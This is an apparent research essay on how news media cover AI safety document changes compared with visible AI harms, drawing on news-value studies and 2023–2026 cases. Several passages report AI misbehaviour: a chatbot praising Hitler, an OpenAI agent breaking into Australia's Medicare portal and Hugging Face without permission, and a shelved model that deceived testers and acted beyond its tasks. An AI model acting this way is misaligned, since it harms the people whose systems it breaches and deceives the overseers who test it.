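| It concerns an issue the party is not known for | +0.64 | +0.35 |
| It announces a bill or similar proposal, not a parliamentary question | +0.30 | +0.39 |
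| It quotes the party's leader, not an ordinary member of parliament | −0.04 | +0.17 |
| It criticises the government | +0.01 | +0.05 |

The figures for leaders and criticism are too small to distinguish from zero in either country. The difference between the countries in the first row makes sense, because all the major Swiss parties share power, while Dutch governing parties have much more influence over policy than the opposition. In both countries, journalists seem to have cared about surprise and whether the announcement might have consequences.

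The experiment supports only part of the prediction that a document change usually needs a named person, a conflict or a powerful actor to become news. It supports the part about power, at least in the Netherlands, but not the parts about named people or conflict. Helfer and Van Aelst suggested that content analyses may find so much conflict and so many leaders because journalists add them later. A journalist first decides that an announcement could make a story, then calls other people for reactions.

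The experiment may also have understated the importance of conflict, because politicians criticise the government every day and a party that proposes a new law already implies that the government has not done enough. A safety researcher who resigns in protest is more unusual and gives up a job to do it. The rank of the person quoted may have mattered little because journalists were already looking at the name of the party. They also rated each release separately, without having to drop another story for it.

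The findings on surprise and consequences suggest which document changes reporters are most likely to cover. A company with a reputation for caution would surprise reporters by dropping a safety pledge, much as a party does by speaking on another party's issue. A change that allows the company to release a more dangerous model has clearer consequences than one that reorganises a committee. This might help explain why the end of Anthropic's pause pledge made headlines when most of the 86 changes in the same document did not, though political journalists in 2013 are only loosely comparable to reporters covering AI.

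Journalists also gave higher ratings to press releases on issues they considered politically important. This complicates comparisons between types of AI event. If editors choose a story about a lawsuit following a death rather than one about a deleted safety test, they may do so because the story has a victim or because they think the death matters more.

No experiment appears to have separated these explanations by offering journalists or readers a document change and a product harm of equal importance. Matching the two for importance would be hard, because the death has already happened, while the deleted test might slightly raise the chance of a disaster that may never happen. Researchers could ask one group of journalists to rate the importance of many invented events, then pair document changes with harms that received the same rating. Other journalists would choose which event in each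 pair to cover, with room for only one. Both events would involve the same company and offer the same amount of detail and the same chance of an exclusive.

If journalists still chose the harm much more often, something other than its importance would be attracting them. The researchers could then remove the victim's name, or add to the document story a person whose injury the deleted test might have prevented, and see which change narrowed the gap. If journalists chose both about equally often, they would have no special preference for victims, and any neglect of document changes would have to come from thinking them less important or never hearing about them.

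## Studies of newsrooms and sources: who brings a story to reporters

Reporters often hear of a story because somebody wants them to. The American sociologists Molotch and Lester built a theory of news on this point in the 1970s. In *Accidents, Scandals, and Routines*, they argued that an occurrence becomes news when someone with a use for it promotes it. They sorted news events by who promotes them and by whether the people responsible intended them.

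### Who promotes an event

In a routine event, people do something on purpose and then publicise it themselves. For example, after an oil spill off Santa Barbara in 1969, President Nixon inspected some beaches and later declared the damage repaired. Someone had cleaned those beaches for his visit, but the coast was still black for miles on either side.

An accident, such as the oil spill itself, is an unplanned event that someone other than the person who caused it publicises. A scandal is a deliberate act that someone else exposes. The term is broader here than usual, because the act need not involve misconduct. In 1974 Molotch and Lester added a fourth type, serendipity, for unplanned events that the people responsible publicise as if they had planned them.

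| Event at an AI company | Did the company intend it? | Who tells reporters? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| It launches a model | Yes | The company | Routine event |
| Its chatbot praises a dictator | No | A user with a screenshot | Accident |
| It hides a failed safety test | Yes | An employee who leaks the result | Scandal |
| It deletes a commitment without comment | Yes | Nobody | Not yet an event |

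The deletion becomes a routine event if the company announces it, with reporters hearing the company's explanation first, but a scandal if a watchdog group finds it. The companies' own accounts did not identify most of the changes that Zhu tested, so reporters can learn of many deletions only from someone else.

An evaluation gap can stay hidden until something goes wrong. In February 1971 an operator at the North American Air Defense Command picked up the wrong tape and sent broadcasters a real emergency alert instead of the usual test. The false alert lasted forty minutes. At one station the paper had jammed, so the message never arrived. A broadcaster elsewhere received it but lacked the courage to announce it, and staff at another station didn't check their machine for five hours. Molotch and Lester concluded that a real alert would have failed, and that nobody would have known this without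 the accident.

They also described how organisations regain control of a story by making the cause of the event seem more complicated. After nerve gas escaped during a test in Utah in 1968 and 6,400 sheep died, the Army suggested that several things, possibly including the gas, had probably killed them. A company sued over a suicide can likewise argue that the death had many causes.

Molotch and Lester went too far in treating importance as a product of people's purposes, since the number of deaths helped predict coverage in the disaster studies. But they also recognised that the press has to report accidents that many people can see, because ignoring them would look like censorship. Promotion should therefore matter most for events that few people notice, such as the deletion of a sentence from a long policy.

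### Material that saves reporters work

In 1982 the communication scholar Oscar Gandy introduced the term "information subsidy" for material that makes a story cheaper to produce. A press release or a ready-made analysis costs a newsroom little because the supplier has paid for the work, hoping to get a message across.

Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008), in *A Compromised Fourth Estate?*, measured how much British journalists relied on public relations and news agency material. They traced the origins of 2,207 domestic stories in five national newspapers and 402 on radio and television, from two weeks in 2006. Nearly one in five newspaper stories and 17% of broadcast stories came mainly or wholly from public relations. The Daily Mail, for example, reproduced a drug company's press release about a hay fever vaccine without adding anything original. Almost half of the newspaper stories came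 mainly or wholly from news agencies or other media, but the papers credited an agency for only 1%.

The figures for public relations are probably too low, because Lewis and colleagues counted only what they could verify. One publicist told them that instead of sending mass press releases, he planted interviews with a few chosen outlets. The study measured where stories came from, not how good they were, and a story that starts with a press release may still be true and worth reading.

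Newsrooms also discard much of this material. *Information Subsidy and Agenda-Building in Local Television News* followed one Indianapolis station for four weeks in 1987. Producers and assignment editors kept less than a quarter of the press releases and similar material at the first screening. They most often kept items from nonprofits and interest groups, and least often those from government and business. A single station in the 1980s is thin evidence, but the result is encouraging for groups that monitor AI companies.

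A group's reputation can also save reporters work, because they need less time to assess a source they already trust. *Source Credibility as 'Information Subsidy'* (2016), a study of Mexican human rights organisations, calls this a "verification subsidy". A watchdog group that had been right about earlier document changes would have this advantage, but could lose it by mistaking a relocated clause for a deleted one.

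### The cost of a deleted sentence

In the earlier hypothetical example, a company quietly deletes its promise of outside testing. A reporter has to do five things to turn that deletion into a story.

1. Notice the edit. The reporter has to keep checking the company's website or get a tip.
2. Compare the versions. This requires the old text, which the company may have taken down. If the company has reorganised the document, software may mark almost every paragraph as new. The promise may also have moved to another document.
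3. Judge its importance. The reporter has to work out which of perhaps dozens of changes alters what the company will do, and whether another clause still provides the same protection.
4. Find someone to quote. There is no victim, and few people have read the framework closely. Those who have may work for a rival developer or a campaign group.
5. Obtain a reply. The company may call the edit a clarification and insist that it will test its models as before. An outsider usually can't check.

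A lawsuit over a death gives a reporter most of this at once. The complaint contains a named plaintiff and defendant, a filing date, a chronological account of events and an accusation. It may also quote the chatbot's messages, and the family's lawyer is usually willing to talk. The reporter still has to ask the company for a reply, but can run the story even if the company declines to comment. The reporter also does not have to establish what caused the death, because the article can attribute the accusation to the plaintiff.

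Lawsuits also reach reporters through channels that newsrooms already watch. Fishman found in *Manufacturing the News* that news organisations cover the world mainly through beats, which send reporters to government agencies and corporate bureaucracies, such as the police and the courts for crime. A courthouse reporter may come across a new complaint during routine work, but no public office issues a daily list of edits to safety frameworks.

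Reporters may spend most of their time on a document story searching for it. If checking a revised framework takes three hours and one revision in ten contains a change an editor would publish, a reporter spends an average of 30 hours checking revisions for each story. If reporting and writing then take eight hours, the total is 38, compared with eight for a lawsuit of similar complexity. A reliable tip about which revision to read would cut the total to 11.

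Language models can now do much of the comparing, as they did for Zhu, so noticing and describing edits should take less work. Judging how much each edit matters is harder to automate, and a program that lists 86 changes can leave an editor with more to do than before.

### Waiting for officials to disagree

A politician's objection would give the reporter someone to quote and a conflict to describe. The political scientist Lance Bennett proposed in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990) that such objections also affect which views reporters consider legitimate. His "indexing" hypothesis is that leading news organisations adjust the range of opinion in their coverage to the range among officials with power over the outcome.

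Bennett tested it on 2,148 New York Times articles and editorials about Nicaragua from 1983 to 1986, when President Reagan wanted Congress to fund the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. Of the 889 opinions on the policy in the news stories, 604 came from American officials and government bodies and 139 from domestic sources outside government. Across 17 periods, opposition on the paper's opinion pages rose and fell with opposition in Congress (a correlation of 0.63).

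In the spring of 1986 the White House campaigned against vulnerable House members who opposed the aid. Congressional opposition then fell from 19% to 5% of the opinions in the paper. Opposition on the opinion pages fell to the bottom of its earlier range, although polls had found that, on average, almost 60% of the public opposed the policy. Bennett had seen something similar in television coverage of El Salvador. When he raised it with the NBC anchor Tom Brokaw, Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do after Congress fell silent.

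Bennett's test has a weakness that Rosengren would have recognised, because it measured congressional opposition using the Times itself. A newspaper that lost interest in critics of the policy could have produced much the same result. Speeches and votes from the congressional record would have provided an independent measure. *Revising the Indexing Hypothesis*, a study of an American crisis with Libya, found a less tidy pattern, in which journalists seemed to look for foreign sources who opposed the dominant American position and gave some members of the American elite too much space and others too little.

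Indexing suggests that reporters will pay more attention to a change in an AI safety document if a senator or regulator objects to it. As in the StarLink affair, officials often have little to disagree about when it comes to a safety framework. New laws may change this. In *What's driving AI coverage for Fields of The Verge* (Roush, 2025), the reporter Hayden Field describes policy as increasingly central to AI coverage because American states are acting on their own. California's disclosure law also gives officials a reason to read the frameworks. Researchers could test the idea by comparing coverage of similarly serious changes that did and did not draw an official objection.

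### Reporters on the AI beat

Cade Metz recalled in The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026) that he was "essentially the only reporter" covering AI at the New York Times when ChatGPT appeared. In his view, AI has since become part of everyone's beat. More reporters now write about it, but many specialise in other subjects and have little reason to know what a safety framework contains. In Canada, newspapers and other established outlets have generally treated AI as business news more than as science and technology, according to research described by the Reuters Institute. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) links uncritical coverage in Brazil to a shortage of expert writers and to the habit of reporting AI as a series of separate episodes.

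The reporters in The Objective's article disagree about how close to get to the companies. Jasmine Sun, who writes a newsletter and contributes to The Atlantic, thinks too few journalists live in San Francisco, and points out that nobody would cover the White House from San Francisco. Metz lives there, but he stresses travelling to places where people see the technology differently. Sun also thinks reporters should accept that executives believe their own forecasts, without assuming the forecasts are right. Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer who also works in public relations, replies that the companies have an incentive to mislead.

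Reporters need less access to cover a change to a company's public framework than to cover most technology stories, because anyone can read the document. They mainly need the company to explain why it made the change. Some technology leaders now give the press very little access. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Mark Zuckerberg invited the journalist Steven Levy to his home in 2018 but later refused almost all dealings with reporters. Such a refusal makes an explanation harder to get, but it also leaves reporters with less access to lose if they publish an awkward story.

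Speed is probably a bigger obstacle. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor interviewed by Straight Arrow, thinks AI coverage mostly lacks follow-up reporting on whether products worked and what they cost people. Newsrooms have often moved on by the time anyone can answer those questions, and even a day's delay can hurt a story. Someone may discover a deleted commitment weeks after the edit, when it no longer looks like news. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic says journalists rush to cover whatever people are discussing in their social media feeds, which makes them more likely to cover a screenshot that thousands of people have already seen.

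Another complaint is that reporters treat AI as a race. *Jockeying for attention*, by Andy Lee Roth and Shealeigh Voitl for the Reynolds Journalism Institute, compares such stories with "horse race" coverage of elections, which concentrates on who is winning. They argue that this coverage exaggerates the leaders' strengths and pushes aside questions about safety, work and the environment. Their article offers advice and does not count how common the frame is. Competition can also make a change to a document newsworthy. Fortune's 2025 story about OpenAI's framework focused on what the company might do if a rival released a dangerous model first.

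Specialist newsletters partly make up for these limits. Sun says she learns more about AI from Twitter and Substack than from any mainstream outlet. A newsletter writer can compare two versions of a policy at length without explaining what a safety framework is, and a general reporter can then use the comparison. But The Objective interviewed only a handful of people, and their habits may not be typical of those who cover the beat.

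### Who pays for AI reporting

Some of the money for training reporters to read technical documents now comes from donors who worry about AI. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, describes the nonprofit Tarbell Center for AI Journalism as "close to the AI safety movement". Its fellows train for three months and then work in a newsroom for nine. Past hosts include CBS News, MIT Technology Review and TIME, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. In October 2026 the center also began a programme of grants for newsrooms, media ventures and series about AI, worth at least $10 million by the end of 2027, according to Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*. The first grant was $480,000 for an NPR video podcast, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*.

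Critics say this buys sympathetic coverage. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* objects that donors sceptical of AI pay the salaries of reporters who then amplify the donors' concerns. According to a Semafor report quoted by Roush (2025) in *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics*, OpenAI complained privately to NBC News about a story by a reporter Tarbell had paid, pointing out that the story mentioned one of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute. The reply, in Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, is that the fellows have complete editorial independence and answer to the newsrooms' own editors. Semafor disclosed that it had briefly taken on a fellow itself and published none of the fellow's work.

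The Future of Life Institute's money is a weak basis for the complaint. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists about $26 million in grants since 2022, of which the institute gave $150,000, or less than 1%. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave 89%. Dependence on a single donor with a strong interest in the subject is a more serious concern. Even if that donor never comments on an article, it can influence coverage by helping decide how many reporters work on AI and what they learn in training.

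AI companies also fund journalism. Tofel (2026) reports in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* that OpenAI has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash, not counting several large one-off gifts, and is now the country's biggest corporate supporter of journalism. Axios disclosed in *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) that OpenAI helps pay for the outlet's expansion into several cities and has access to part of its archive. Axios nevertheless reported that OpenAI and three rivals had weakened their commitments to pause. One critical story can't rule out influence, but it shows that Axios can still report critically on this subject while taking OpenAI's money.

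The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* criticises both the industry's grants and its "extinction narratives". The nine journalists in the Center's 2026–27 programme will investigate physical infrastructure, governments' use of AI models and surveillance. Donors' interests may therefore affect which harms get specialist reporters. Researchers could test whether funding also changes the stories by comparing how funded and unfunded reporters at the same outlet cover the same events, including whom they quote and whether they disclose a donor's connection to a source.

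### Groups that watch the documents

Several groups already do some of the labour-intensive work behind stories based on documents. The Midas Project's Watchtower flags edits for reporters and offers a first judgement of their importance. Open Terms Archive makes versions easier to compare but leaves readers to judge the changes themselves. The Future of Life Institute's index provides experts' opinions, but it is published periodically and may appear long after a particular edit.

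Reporters sometimes use this work. In May 2025 TechCrunch reported that xAI had missed its own deadline for publishing a final safety framework, and credited the Midas Project, which had kept track of the date, with pointing this out. This is one example, and there seems to be no count of how many entries in these logs lead to articles.

Searching the news for the groups' names would probably undercount the stories that came from their logs, since reporters may credit a watchdog's log as rarely as British newspapers credited news agencies. It would be better to record the date of each log entry and check whether articles about the same change appeared before or after it. Researchers could also ask the reporters how they found the story. The groups probably log the changes they expect to interest people, so a high rate of coverage for logged changes wouldn't prove that the log caused the coverage.

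### The case for editors' choices

An editor may have good reasons to cover the lawsuit and leave out the deleted commitment. The lawsuit concerns a death that has happened, and the complaint contains evidence readers can examine, while the deletion may never hurt anyone. Warzel thinks a healthy press should concentrate on what AI can do now instead of on hypotheticals, and many deleted clauses guard against dangers that are still hypothetical. If a newspaper covered every edit that might matter, its readers would soon stop paying attention to the few that did.

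A specialist outlet may also be the better place for such a story. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which scientists from the atomic bomb project founded in 1945, has long covered dangers that daily papers mostly ignore. CJR's *John Mecklin on AI as an existential story* (2023) quotes the Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, on putting "the most important things first and most strongly", by which he means threats to civilisation. A weakened safeguard can be a major story for the Bulletin's readers. If they include regulators, investors and AI companies' employees, an article with a small audience might put more pressure on a company than a short item in a national newspaper.

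The argument from verification is weaker than it seems. A reporter with both versions of a company's framework can show that the company dropped a promise of outside tests. That is often easier than proving that a chatbot caused a suicide, which a court may take years to decide. In both stories, the basic event is certain but its connection to harm is disputed. Editors already print accusations from lawsuits while making that uncertainty clear, and they could treat a deleted commitment the same way.

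There is also a case for reporting on a safeguard before it fails, while readers and officials can still act. The 1971 alert system had been weak for some time before an operator picked up the wrong tape, and the country was lucky to learn this from a mistake instead of an attack. Reporters could hardly have known, because the weakness lay in untested procedures at hundreds of stations. Reporters today can find a deleted commitment on a public website, although it takes work.

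Under this reply, a general newspaper need not report every change. The reply applies best when a change removes a protection against severe harm, nothing else in the company's policies replaces that protection, and officials or customers could still persuade the company to reverse the change. An editor who ignores such a change because nobody has died yet is requiring, as evidence, the harm that the safeguard was meant to prevent.

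## Case comparisons: visible harms and changed documents

The earlier scoring exercise predicted that a document change or evaluation gap usually needs a named person, a conflict or a powerful actor before it becomes news. Some real cases from 2023 to 2026 fit that prediction and others do not. The cases are hand-picked, so they can show how events become news but not how often. Changes that nobody reported are missing unless an outside record lists them. There are no published daily article counts for these cases, so the dates when coverage declined are approximate.

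### Four visible harms

On February 16, 2023, the New York Times published columnist Kevin Roose's long conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and urged him to leave his wife. The story was surprising and entertaining, and anyone could read the full transcript. Roose was reporting his own experience, so he did not need a source. A day later Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, which left users with fewer strange replies to post.

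After Grok praised Hitler on July 8, 2025, X users shared screenshots, and major news outlets reported the story within a day. That week, xAI deleted posts, apologised, and released a new model, Grok 4, without a system card. Nolan reported the missing card in Fortune later that month. Part of the delay was unavoidable, because a reporter can't call a document missing on the day a model comes out.

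The third case has lasted much longer. On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in California, and the New York Times and NBC News reported it the same day. Adam's father testified in the Senate that September, and other families sued. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued the company, following Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Their complaints also cover delusions, violence and dangerous medical advice, so nobody can trace them to one family's case. But a lawsuit gives reporters new events to cover, such as filings, hearings and similar suits, while a screenshot gives them little after the first week.

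In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the story was still running in November. The breach involved a famous company, a national institution and a machine acting without permission. Those features could not attract reporters while the people who needed to know were unaware of the breach, so this kind of harm can stay as hidden as a clause deleted from a document.

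### Documents and missing tests in 2025

On February 4, 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which included weapons and surveillance. Bloomberg's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) used screenshots of the old page. The Washington Post's *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) noted that the list was still there on January 30. The two versions were unusually easy to compare because the missing text was a list with a plain heading, and readers already know what weapons are.

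No resignation or official protest seems to have prompted these reports. Reporters linked the edit to well-known people and an old conflict. *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), an AFP story in Fortune, placed the edit "just weeks into the Trump presidency" in its headline and mentioned in a photo caption that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had attended the inauguration. Gizmodo's *Google Lifts Self-Imposed Ban on Using AI for Weapons and Surveillance* referred to the pressure on Google in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone images with AI. Amnesty International's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) came out on February 6, after the first coverage, so this protest can't have caused that coverage. The burst of news reports ended within days.

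Google's late model card took longer to become a story, and the press returned to it several times. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, and the newsletter Transformer soon complained that the release broke promises to the American government. On April 9, Nolan and Kahn (2025) framed the release the same way in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16. A day later, Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, cited an expert who called it "meager". Google produced a longer report in late June. In late August, Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust.

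An unpublished evaluation scored lowest of the three invented events earlier, but a single score doesn't measure how long an event stays newsworthy. A deletion soon looks old, while a missing report gives reporters another occasion to write about it with every deadline, partial release or complaint. Google's promises to governments also made its late document more newsworthy, because they gave reporters a standard to judge the company by and made the delay a possible breach of faith.

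OpenAI itself announced the revision of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025. The same day, TechCrunch's *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) took its headline from a single clause. The Decoder, a trade publication, listed that clause with other changes, including new reports on safeguards, and mentioned the condition that overall risk must not increase. On April 16, Fortune added a statement from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and the criticism that testing for disinformation had become voluntary.

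The first report therefore came within a day of the announcement, without a public fight to prompt it. TechCrunch illustrated it with a photograph of Sam Altman taken at Davos more than a year earlier. A researcher coding the published page might record the presence of a famous person, although the picture had nothing to do with the revision. Pichai's photograph raises the same problem. Both are small examples of what Caple and Bednarek describe as constructed newsworthiness.

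Much of the coverage of missing reports came from Fortune, where Nolan wrote or co-wrote the stories on Gemini in April and Grok in July. If one of the few reporters on the subject changed beats, evaluation gaps could look less newsworthy, and a model based only on the properties of events would not explain why.

### Anthropic's pause pledge in February and November

TIME broke the news that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), the wiki Issuepedia's record of the article, dates it to 3 p.m. Eastern time on February 24, 2026, and says that company officials told TIME of the change. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that pausing alone made little sense while competitors kept going. The company published its own announcement (2026) the same day. In Molotch and Lester's terms this was a routine event, since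 Anthropic publicised its own decision.

Other outlets followed quickly. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Wall Street Journal's headline was "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments". Even PC Gamer, a games magazine, covered the story.

Many of these stories connected the policy to a larger dispute. That week Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, threatened to end a $200 million contract unless Anthropic gave up restrictions on military use of its models. In CNN's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, Duffy and Eadicicco put the dispute in the headline, although a source had told them that the two matters were unrelated. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* made the same connection for readers in India. Fortune (2026) covered the policy under a subheading in an article about Hegseth's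 meeting with Dario Amodei.

The Pentagon dispute probably added to the coverage more than it prompted it, since TIME's headline mentioned only the pledge. The change was also important in its own right. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund called it the policy's most significant update so far. CNN called the change surprising from Anthropic, which fits Helfer and Van Aelst's results.

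The end of this first wave is hard to date. A keyword search would count even articles that gave the policy only a few paragraphs, as Fortune's article about the Pentagon did. The pledge was no longer new by summer, but Axios returned to it in July in its article on four companies' weakened commitments.

The story returned again in November, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public statement. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself and says the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and several mathematicians with Fields Medals. Max Tegmark signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. The signers' fame made the statement newsworthy, and so did the surprise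 of seeing people who normally oppose each other agree in public.

The organisers released it on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, and the Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), opened with the offering. The next day, Constantin (2026) covered it for the technology news site The Next Web in *'Not a safe AI company'*, and Frank (2026) covered it for the Swiss site Watson in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*. About 430 people had signed when Frank's article appeared. By November 24 there were more than 1,000 signatories, according to the organisers' newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

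Unlike most comparisons, this one can hold the underlying fact constant, because the February and November stories both covered the February change. By November the change had new people attached to it, who helped bring it back into the news but also made it less prominent in the story. The pledge was the headline in February, but Constantin's article had a headline about Nobel and Turing winners and included the pledge as part of one of three charges, after self-improving AI. A reader could finish the November story knowing who was angry with Anthropic and hardly notice what the policy used to require.

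The signers' effect also can't be separated from the timing. Reporters were already writing about Anthropic that week, and the organisers could count on that. The same names might have attracted less attention in a quiet week, and a long profile of a company about to sell shares might have mentioned the lost pledge even without the statement.

The word "quietly" doesn't suit the pause pledge, which Anthropic's own officials had explained to TIME. It better suits some other changes in the same document, such as the dropped list of capabilities that Anthropic did not identify in its account of the revision. The organisers still had good reason to cite the well-known change, because reporters could check it easily and readers may have heard of it.

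### A shelved model and its tests

GPT-6.1 Astra became news because OpenAI had tested it. On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the model's planned October release. OpenAI confirmed that day that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) in TheWrap, which mostly covers entertainment. The next day, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cited the New York Times in reporting that alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend, had found deception and actions beyond the tasks the model had been given.

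The story had no victim and, at first, no public dispute, but it reported a result that had led a leading company to give up a product it was about to launch. Headline writers also presented the model as an actor. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) gave it the role that a dishonest employee might have in another story. Galtung thought an event needs an identifiable actor to become news, and AI can apparently fill that role when no person does. The story also continued an existing one, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

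This makes evaluation results much easier to report than evaluation gaps. If OpenAI had released the model and left out the worrying results, reporters could have written about the omission but would have had no example of the model lying. This creates an unfortunate incentive, because a company that runs a test, finds a problem and holds the model back may get worse headlines than one that never publishes the test. The headlines in this case also gave OpenAI some credit by making clear that it had stopped the release, but a wary executive may remember only the problem they reported.

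Reporters had another OpenAI story within three days, which probably displaced coverage of the shelved model quickly. Nobody has measured whether that coverage would have lasted longer in a slower news week.

### Three dismissals and a rewritten rulebook

Two events at OpenAI in October 2026 can be compared. The company dismissed three safety researchers at the start of the month, and at the end it reorganised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave.

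The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. TechCrunch, Quartz, Fox Business and Decrypt followed with articles based on its report, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information. The Journal's first version did not name the researchers, but a later version identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Since the story first ran without names, the conflict between a company and its safety staff was probably enough to make it newsworthy.

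A second wave of coverage came on October 9, after the researchers published a letter. Engadget reported on the letter in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026). The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gave Korbak's account that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. The story now had named people, two sides and an accusation that readers could judge.

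The AP article appeared under the same headline on the sites of ABC News (2026) and WTXL (2026), a television station in Tallahassee, Florida. A count of outlets would record three, but one reporter wrote the story, and WTXL received it through its owner's news service. Syndication is much better evidence of how far a story could reach than of how many editors weighed it against other stories.

OpenAI announced the other event itself on October 29, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version groups its guidance under five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Reuters reported the update that day, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) appeared the same day, and the French trade publication Le Monde Informatique followed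 on October 30 with *OpenAI réorganise son Model Spec* (2026). These articles described the new structure without presenting it as a scandal.

| | Dismissals | Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Who brought it out | The Wall Street Journal, then the researchers | OpenAI |
| First week | Business, technology and general news outlets | A news agency and the technology press |
| Person or conflict | Both | Neither |
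| Return to the news | After eight days, with the letter | A specialist's analysis after five days |

The dismissals seem to have spread further and drawn more attention later, as the prediction suggests. But the comparison is less fair than it looks, because the revision had not obviously made the document worse. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He called the Spec potentially OpenAI's most important document, but told readers they could skip his post unless they had a reason to study such details. A reporter who gave the revision only a short article may have judged it correctly. Deleting a firm rule against deceiving users would be more comparable to the dismissals.

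The two types of story compete, but one can also bring coverage to the other. Chan reported for AP that the researchers wanted OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company and to preserve the ability to monitor its models. Dry commitments like these, typical of safety documents, would be unlikely to reach a television station in Tallahassee on their own, but a station there carried them as part of a story about a personnel dispute.

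### Edits that stayed obscure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight revisions between September 2023 and July 2026 in a changelog that can serve as a small outside record. Only version 3.0 is known to have made headlines around the world.

One of the smaller changes did get press coverage. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections, and *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the freelance journalist's newsletter Obsolete, reported that the original promise was gone. The main version history did not mention the removal, though a linked PDF marked it. A reader pointed to the changelog of version 2.1, dated March 31, so the removal seems to have gone unreported for almost two months.

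No scandal or protest had drawn attention to that edit. A model's release gave the writer a reason to look back at what Anthropic had promised to do at this point, and TIME had just published Kaplan's warning that the model might help someone make a dangerous virus. A change to a document may therefore become more newsworthy when the situation the document was written for arrives, even if nobody has resigned or sued.

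The article also shows why editors hesitate. After publication, Anthropic pointed out that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The newsletter added that response and replied that the original promise had also covered the detailed tests that would warn of the danger. It also clarified where the company had disclosed the change. The central observation still held, but the dispute was now about what counts as defining a level, and a general reader would need several paragraphs to follow it.

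Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, about a week before that release. It narrowed the security requirements for the third level, according to EgoistAI's blog post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*. Loosening a requirement just before the first model had to meet it seems newsworthy, but the change doesn't seem to have been widely reported. This may be an example of neglect, though only a proper archive search could confirm it.

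Some obscure revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026, version 3.2 authorised Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, according to Anthropic's log. Someone who read only the headlines would have heard about the February retreat but probably not about this addition. Negativity predicts that difference, but the February change, which ended a pledge to pause, was also bigger.

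Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a small compliance site, covered version 3.3 in May. It confirmed the date and version number but said some details of the changes were unavailable. A publication whose readers have to track such policies will report an update even if it has hardly any ordinary news value. The news value a document needs to get covered therefore depends on the outlet, and no single threshold applies to all of "the news".

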